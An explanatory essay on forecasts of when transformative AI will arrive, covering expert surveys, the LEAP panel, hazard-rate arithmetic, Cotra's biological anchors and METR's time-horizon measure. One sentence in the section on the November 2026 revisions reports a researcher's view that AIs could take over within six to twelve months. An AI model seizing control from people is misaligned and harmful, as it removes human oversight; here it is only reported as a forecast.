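# When Transformative AI Will Arrive: The Forecasts, the Nuclear Fission Analogy and Shifts of Power

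## What the forecasts are about and how to read them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of when it, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Their estimates range from 2027 to well beyond 2050. The timing matters to governments and firms because transformative AI could change what each of them can obtain from the others by force or bargaining.

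Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give one of the earlier forecasts. In November 2026, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, in 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 for AGI, if it comes before 2100 at all. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047 and be able to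 take over every occupation by 2116.

Some of this spread is real disagreement. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked. But these forecasters were also answering different questions.

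### The targets

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One very general system would qualify, and so would many narrow ones if together they changed the world enough. Because nobody can measure "as large as the Industrial Revolution" directly, modellers often substitute something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive work.

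AGI is defined by ability, and there is no agreed test for it. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes a test: train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. The Forecasting Research Institute set its panel a stricter commercial test. The system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor.

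Answers about when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The definition they used required only that AI perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The sample is tiny, but informed people give both "already here" and "2050" as answers to a question about AGI.

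AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, avoids the word. Its main target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to set aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and the instructions added: "Think feasibility, not adoption." (An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same label for machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.)

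The second target in the same survey, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording requires only that people "could build" the machines. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Read literally, the definitions therefore imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The respondents, a separate group for each question, put it 69 years later. That gap is hard to justify by any belief about machines, and the phrasing of the questions probably explains a good part of it.

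The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones that concern work inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues expect the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A more advanced milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The first two definitions depend on what a company would choose in a situation it never actually faces, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when either milestone has been reached.

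An automated coder may not be transformative by itself, but these forecasters care about it because they expect AI that does AI research to speed up later AI development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes a company using a Superhuman AI Researcher to build better AI, with more broadly capable AI following quickly. Anyone who reads 2027 as a date for transformative AI is assuming that this will happen.

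### Capability, deployment and change in society

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First a capability exists, most likely inside the company that developed it. Then companies build it into products and everyday work. Finally, its effects begin to show in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. HLMI, FAOL and the automated coder all belong to the first stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale within a price limit, so it partly belongs to the second. Transformative AI belongs to the third. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

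Nobody knows how long the gaps will be. American factories began using electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The first stage can matter most for security, because a firm or a state can use a dangerous capability without selling it.

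In late 2026, AI capability is well ahead of social change. In September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, and by October it seems to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd (2026) cautions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation of the first result may take years. *AI #196*, by thezvi, has since passed on a second-hand report that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, with human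 researchers still in control. Yet Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter pieces of real research work than benchmarks suggest.

The METR finding is the largest single reason Lifland and colleagues give for their move to 2027, so it deserves some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

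### Medians and hazard rates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined kind of AI arrives. Survey respondents give only a few pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can stretch far to the right, to each person's answers and averaged the results. The combined curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of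 AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues).

The median forecast is the date by which the chance that transformative AI has arrived reaches 50%. It could arrive earlier, though readers often take the median for the date when the forecaster expects it and see little to worry about until then. Readers can see the earlier risk in the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in the next year, given that it has not happened yet.

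Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year and the median lies 24 years away, as 2050 does from 2026. Call the yearly chance *h*. The chance of getting through 24 years without an arrival is then one half:

(1 − *h*)²⁴ = 0.5, so *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/24) ≈ 0.0285

That is just under 2.9% a year. Over five years the chance is 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵, or about 13%. The 2023 survey's median was also 24 years ahead. A constant hazard would have implied a chance of about 11% over the first four years, close to the survey's actual 10% by 2027.

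The same assumption shows how one belief can yield several headline dates. With a constant hazard, the most likely year is always the next one, because transformative AI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before then. For a forecast made at the end of 2026, the most likely year is 2027, the median is 2050, and the average is around 2061 because of the long tail of later dates. Readers may want to check which of these a forecaster has quoted.

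The median also doesn't determine the near-term risk. A bell curve centered on 2050, with about two-thirds of the probability between 2042 and 2058, would have the same median but give transformative AI a less than 1% chance of arriving in the next five years. For anyone planning through 2031, the difference between 1% and 13% matters more than the shared median.

A constant hazard is only a simplifying assumption. If AI speeds up AI research, the hazard should rise as systems improve. It could also fall. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the human research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability thinly over many of those years.

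Under a constant hazard, each year without an arrival also moves the median one year later, even though nobody has changed their mind. Recent forecasts have instead moved earlier. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025 and of two to three in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Changes like these reflect new evidence or a new reading of it, though Hassabis has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the matter seriously.

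### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event assuming that something else holds. Several of the headline dates above are conditional. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption could fail, because Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and President Trump opposes. If a slowdown is possible and would delay the milestone, the overall chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is lower than their conditional forecast.

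The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 depends on a different "if". Its median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, supposing that it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. To get the plain chance by 2050, multiply:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the unconditional median must be later than 2050. The median falls where the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The panel's conditional curve is at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

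This calculation is only illustrative, because the 80% and the 2050 are each the median of many answers and may come from different people. For example, suppose one panelist gives a 50% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. A second gives 80% and 90%, and a third gives 95% and 20%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 72% and 19%, with a median of 25%.

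The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could differ from the chance that it exists. On another question, about a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, the 23% figure was the average expert's guess at the share of panelists who would say that the scenario best matched reality. A reader commented under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post presenting the panel, that the institute had reworded its report to make this clear after criticism.

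### Reasoning from the mechanism and from past cases

One way to estimate these probabilities is to reason forward from the causes of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this with METR's finding. AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI. If each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The argument uses the most specific evidence available, but it holds only if the acceleration compounds and benchmark scores reflect real research ability. Naam doubts that the scores do, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong.

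The other way is to ignore the mechanism and look at how similar cases turned out. These cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. Suppose that, across many ambitious goals, inventors succeeded in 3% of the years they spent trying. A forecaster who knew nothing about neural networks could use 3% as the hazard rate for transformative AI and get a median about 23 years away.

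The forecast then depends on which cases count as similar. Deployment would take decades if AI resembles electric power but months if it resembles consumer software. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value because they regard AGI as unprecedented. But a forecaster who rejects all analogies and extends a trend line still relies on past cases, by assuming that trends of this sort usually continue. A single case such as nuclear fission can show what evidence experts had before a breakthrough and how they interpreted it, but it cannot supply a base rate, which requires counting failed searches as well as successful ones.

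## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters

Most published dates for AGI or HLMI come from asking people. AI researchers know the technology, company insiders see systems before the public does, and superforecasters have unusually accurate records, though mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. None of them has seen a comparable event, so the wording of a question can change the answer greatly. AI Impacts measured this effect by asking randomly chosen groups of researchers the same question in different words.

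### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. The first two rounds surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, both major machine-learning conferences, and asked almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Another group ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so its forecast dates are hard to compare with those from AI Impacts' surveys.

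In 2022, 738 researchers took part in the AI Impacts survey. For 2023, AI Impacts added four more publication venues and emailed 20,066 authors. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses, answered at least one question. Sandkühler and colleagues report that authors from the new venues gave similar answers to authors from the original two, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change in forecast dates.

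AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey, the newest large survey of AI researchers, in December 2024 and published it about 21 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies.

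The table gives the year by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance. The first three rows come from Sandkühler and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date by which researchers gave even odds of HLMI barely moved in the six years after 2016. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. That date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 one. Sandkühler and colleagues tested the 2022–2023 change on the respondents who had to name a year and found it far too large to be due to chance.

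Forecasts for individual tasks did not follow the same pattern as the forecast for machines doing everything. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and on average the 50% date came forward by only one year. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. Some delay is natural, because a forecast that a machine will do a task by 2021 has to change if none has done it by 2022. But the researchers pushed back many of the specific milestones while bringing forward the date at which machines would do everything, which suggests that the general date partly reflects their mood about the field.

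### Combining thousands of answers

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, but the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

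The way the curves are averaged matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000. AI Impacts instead averages the respondents' probabilities for each year. This average barely changes when a small probability is replaced by a tiny one. If one respondent gives 10% and another 1%, the average is 5.5%, and if the second gives 0.1% instead, it is still 5.05%.

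Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. The same two pairs of answers then combine to 3.2% and 1.0%, so a more extreme doubter lowers the result much more. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the survey because so many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value moves the result to 0% or 100%. He took the median probability instead, but said he had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

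The choice between the average and the median affects the early years most. AI Impacts' method, which uses the average, gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031. The median reaches 20% later, because a minority of respondents with very high near-term probabilities pulls the average up. A planner might reasonably want to count that minority, but the typical researcher puts the chance by 2031 below 20%.

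### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the version that AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. In the other version, the fixed-years framing, respondents gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%.

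People asked for a year put even odds about 20 years away, while people asked for a probability put them about 40 years away. After curve-fitting and averaging, Sandkühler and colleagues get 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the two groups should have held the same views. The headline date in 2023 would have been about 2040 if AI Impacts had asked everyone for a year, and about 2057 if it had asked everyone for a probability. The published date of 2047 blends the two.

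The effect also appears for ordinary jobs. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Among respondents who named the year themselves, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has shown why this happens. Respondents may take the years in the question as a hint about what range is sensible, and they may hesitate to commit to a high probability for any particular date. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't limited to one sample. It doesn't explain the shift towards earlier dates, because even the 2023 group with the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with 37 for the combined 2022 sample.

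### Why occupations come 69 years after tasks

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is larger than any difference caused by whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. In the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years. The median respondent to the FAOL question gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job.

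Three features of the questionnaire could contribute. The first is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who fears a war or an economic collapse could therefore give FAOL a later date. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the main explanation. In Adamczewski's table of AI Impacts' results, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the chance of HLMI is above 50%. Suppose the two events are the same and that the whole difference comes from disruption:

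P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by 2051, given no disruption) ≤ 0.20

P(no disruption) ≤ 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

The researchers would have to believe there is at least a 60% chance that science will suffer a major disruption before 2051. Nothing else in their answers suggests that they believe this.

The order of the questions seems more important. Before reaching FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen, so they already had a hard case in mind. The HLMI group was asked about "every task" without those earlier questions, and may have pictured a generally very capable machine instead of checking whether there were any tasks it couldn't do.

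The word "occupation" may also have led respondents to consider whether society would accept the change, even though the instructions told them to ignore adoption. A surgeon's job, for example, brings to mind licences, hospitals and patients who want a human surgeon. Sandkühler and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, and Portfolio reports the same uncertainty about the 56-year gap in the fourth round.

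Most respondents can't have been basing their dates on a worked-out view of AI progress, because someone with such a view would give roughly the same answer to the HLMI and FAOL questions. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This estimate assumes that progress doesn't speed up and that people can judge how much distance remains.

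Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported its forecast for either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both. He recommends treating the two as different wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

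Pooling forecasts stops people from picking the date that suits them, but there's no particular reason for the truth to lie in the middle. The FAOL group had thought about concrete jobs before answering, which counts in its favor unless those jobs made them think about adoption. The range of opinion Adamczewski reports is more informative than any single year. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, and a quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of answers was near 0% and another was near 100%, so the average falls between them, where there are few respondents.

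### Who answers the surveys

Survey results may be biased when only 10% or 15% of people respond. AI Impacts tried to address this with a 2023 pilot that offered payment to one group of 1,003 authors and none to another. After comparing the response rates, it decided to pay everyone $50. Most groups it could identify responded at similar rates, but authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

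Records of citations and career length, however, don't show what the people who ignored the email think. Suppose a third of the field expects HLMI before 2050, and those people are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about the future of AI. Half of the respondents would then expect HLMI before 2050, and checking citations would not reveal the bias.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Where someone studied is not evidence of when HLMI will arrive, so the headline date depends partly on who publishes at these conferences in a given year.

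The surveys probably also include too few people from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts attributes this to those companies publishing less and less at the venues it samples from. Including more of these researchers would add information, since they have the best view of unreleased systems. It would also add bias, since they tend to own shares in the companies and many joined because they already believed that AGI was close.

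### The LEAP panel

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) follows the same people over time. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. A separate group of superforecasters answers the same questions. The institute invites experts for their standing in the field, so the panel isn't a random sample either. But if analysts compare only the people who answered in both rounds, changes between rounds can't come from a change in who replied.

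The eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 under the same assumption, or about 20% without it. The definition of AGI is slightly uncertain because the main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post uses the standard of a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote uses a higher one, beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work.

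Another question in that round was closer to a forecast of transformative AI. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10. The two add up to a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as that of agriculture. The superforecasters' figures add up to 31.5%.

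Experts seem to think that AI is more likely to change the world as much as agriculture did by 2040 than to meet the institute's definition of AGI by 2039. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians. The beliefs are also compatible, because AI could transform the economy while still losing to the best professionals in some occupations. But given what AI Impacts found about wording, some of the difference may come from how the questions were phrased. Even so, anyone who uses the 2050 figure as a date for transformative AI is probably underestimating how likely the panel thinks it is in the near term.

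The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One level separates credit cards from electricity. Between the two surveys, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The small average increase therefore combines many larger individual changes in both directions.

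Experts and superforecasters were also close on questions about the nearer future. The institute asked when an AI system would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

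The superforecasters' agreement with the experts does not confirm the experts' date. Superforecasters have shown their skill on questions that resolve within months, where they get regular feedback, but they get none on a forecast for 2047. They may also agree because they lack their own knowledge of neural networks and give weight to what the experts say. AI researchers, as Sandkühler and colleagues point out, are experts in their field but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

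Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the wording of a LEAP question that offered respondents slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Anyone who expects something outside the three has to pick the nearest, so the share choosing "slow" may include people who expect much less progress than that scenario describes.

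Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, give earlier dates than either the experts or the superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues put the markets' central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Traders have much less reason to be accurate when the payoff is ten years away than when a question resolves soon, and people who bet on AGI are likely to take it seriously already. Market questions also use their own definitions, often with easier tests than LEAP's.

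### Where the forecasters disagree

Some of the spread in dates comes from disagreement about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. According to Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

Some of these researchers think that AGI needs a breakthrough and yet expect it within five years or think it is already here. Of the 103 respondents, 54 think it needs a breakthrough, while 68 think it already exists (22.3%) or expect it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%), so at least 19 must hold both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, perhaps with AI's help, or they may not have compared their two answers. The survey can't settle which, because its sample was small and open to anyone who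 had contributed to an AI paper or preprint.

The other disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents to assess the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. It found that 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

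The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether, in the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts on AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts' estimate was already higher. Much of the superforecasters' doubt was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research, and less about what would follow if it did.

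This disagreement affects how to read the surveys. Someone who thinks acceleration is unlikely can put HLMI in the 2040s by extending the recent pace of progress. Someone who expects acceleration has little reason to think machines will master the last difficult tasks decades after they can first do research. Evidence about AI's effect on research should therefore change the forecasts of people who expect acceleration a lot, and those of people who don't only a little.

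### The revisions of November 2026

Such evidence arrived in November 2026, when METR reported that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. No large survey reflects it yet. Several individuals have taken it into account, and their dates are far earlier than the survey medians. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, so his median seems to be in 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

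The press soon reported the change. On November 19, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on the military news site Defense One, cited experts who said superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "Superintelligence is arriving." The article uses the term for a self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every domain. Wang gave no year, but said that what people do over the next year would matter greatly. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, which is a deadline for legislation and not a forecast of AGI in 2027.

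Executives have reasons to talk up the technology, because investors and recruits want to join a company that is close to a major breakthrough. Wang's message only partly fits that motive, since he also called on the industry to change course and said that society should not hand itself over to AI. Such warnings invite regulation that could cost his company money. Sceptics also have professional positions to defend, and a researcher who has said for years that current methods will fail risks their reputation by announcing otherwise. These incentives are a reason to discount confident statements on both sides, but they aren't evidence of which side is wrong.

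A bigger problem is that these people are not independent of each other. They read the same METR report and one another's reactions to it. Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only when the errors differ. Suppose that *N* forecasters are equally accurate and that any two of their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then as good as the average of this many independent forecasters:

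*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between respondents were 0.2, any number of them would be worth at most five independent ones, and the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would be worth about five. The true correlation is unknown, but these researchers attend the same conferences and had all just watched the launch of ChatGPT. The large sample makes the estimate of researchers' average opinion very precise, as Sandkühler and colleagues note of the narrow band around their 2023 curve, but it doesn't make that opinion correct.

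thezvi thinks that the direction of the November revisions is right and that some people are now overreacting, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also thinks that most of them should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development. If so, the cluster of new dates reflects when people read METR's report more than when the evidence appeared, and each further revision adds little to the case for 2027.

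## Models that extrapolate computing power and measured ability

Forecasters can also measure something that has grown steadily and extend the trend until it reaches a level they consider transformative. The date still depends on judgement about what to measure and how much is enough. But a reader can change one assumption and work out how far the date moves, which is hard to do with a survey answer.

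### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model and when somebody could afford it. AI systems could do little useful work by themselves at the time, so she had no good trend in ability to extend and based her estimate on the human brain instead. She assumed that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second and that a transformative model would need about ten times as many.

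Cotra used several methods, which she called anchors, to estimate the computation needed to train such a model. The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed since neurons first appeared, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the genome anchor, she assumed that a model needs about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

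Cotra gave most weight to three neural network anchors. Each is an estimate of the computation needed to train a model that uses about as much computation as a brain, based on how existing networks improved with size and data. The anchors differ in how long the model must act before it gets feedback. Feedback is immediate for predicting the next word, but might take months for learning to run a research project. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to this delay.

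To turn these totals into dates, Cotra projected how much computation the largest training run could buy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output. If the algorithms also take two and a half years, the three trends add up to:

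1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year

A thousandfold error in the amount of computation needed is about ten doublings, which shifts the date by about eight years while spending is rising at this rate and about twelve years once it levels off. Cotra could therefore be unsure of the requirement by many orders of magnitude and still get a date within this century. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that companies could train one without such long waits for feedback.

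Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI needs, which depends on algorithms nobody has found yet. He also pointed out that forecasters have long put human-level AI about thirty years away, whatever the current year, as Cotra did with her first median. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner but declined to give probabilities.

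Holden Karnofsky replied that he valued the framework more for setting rough bounds on the date than for picking out a year. Another reply was that hardware drives the discovery of algorithms, because researchers find the methods that their computers let them test. If so, a forecaster can follow hardware trends without specifying future algorithms. However, newer algorithms often work better than older ones even on old hardware. Researchers would have used them earlier if they had thought of them, so a lack of ideas also seems to limit progress. But if progress depends on ideas that nobody has had, it could just as easily be slower than the hardware trend as faster, so Yudkowsky's objection doesn't by itself support an early date.

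Companies have since trained AI models with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP without producing transformative AI, so the lifetime anchor in its simplest form was too low. The higher anchors remain untested. Sarma and colleagues report that newer forecasting models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s, but warn that no one has independently validated the influential ones. Forecasters have less need to compare AI with the brain now that AI does work they can measure directly. Cotra now works at METR and uses its time horizons to make her short-range forecasts.

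### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version with a 50% success rate. For most of 2026, METR measured time horizons with a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task was self-contained, and a program could check the result.

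METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. AI systems then attempt each task several times. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

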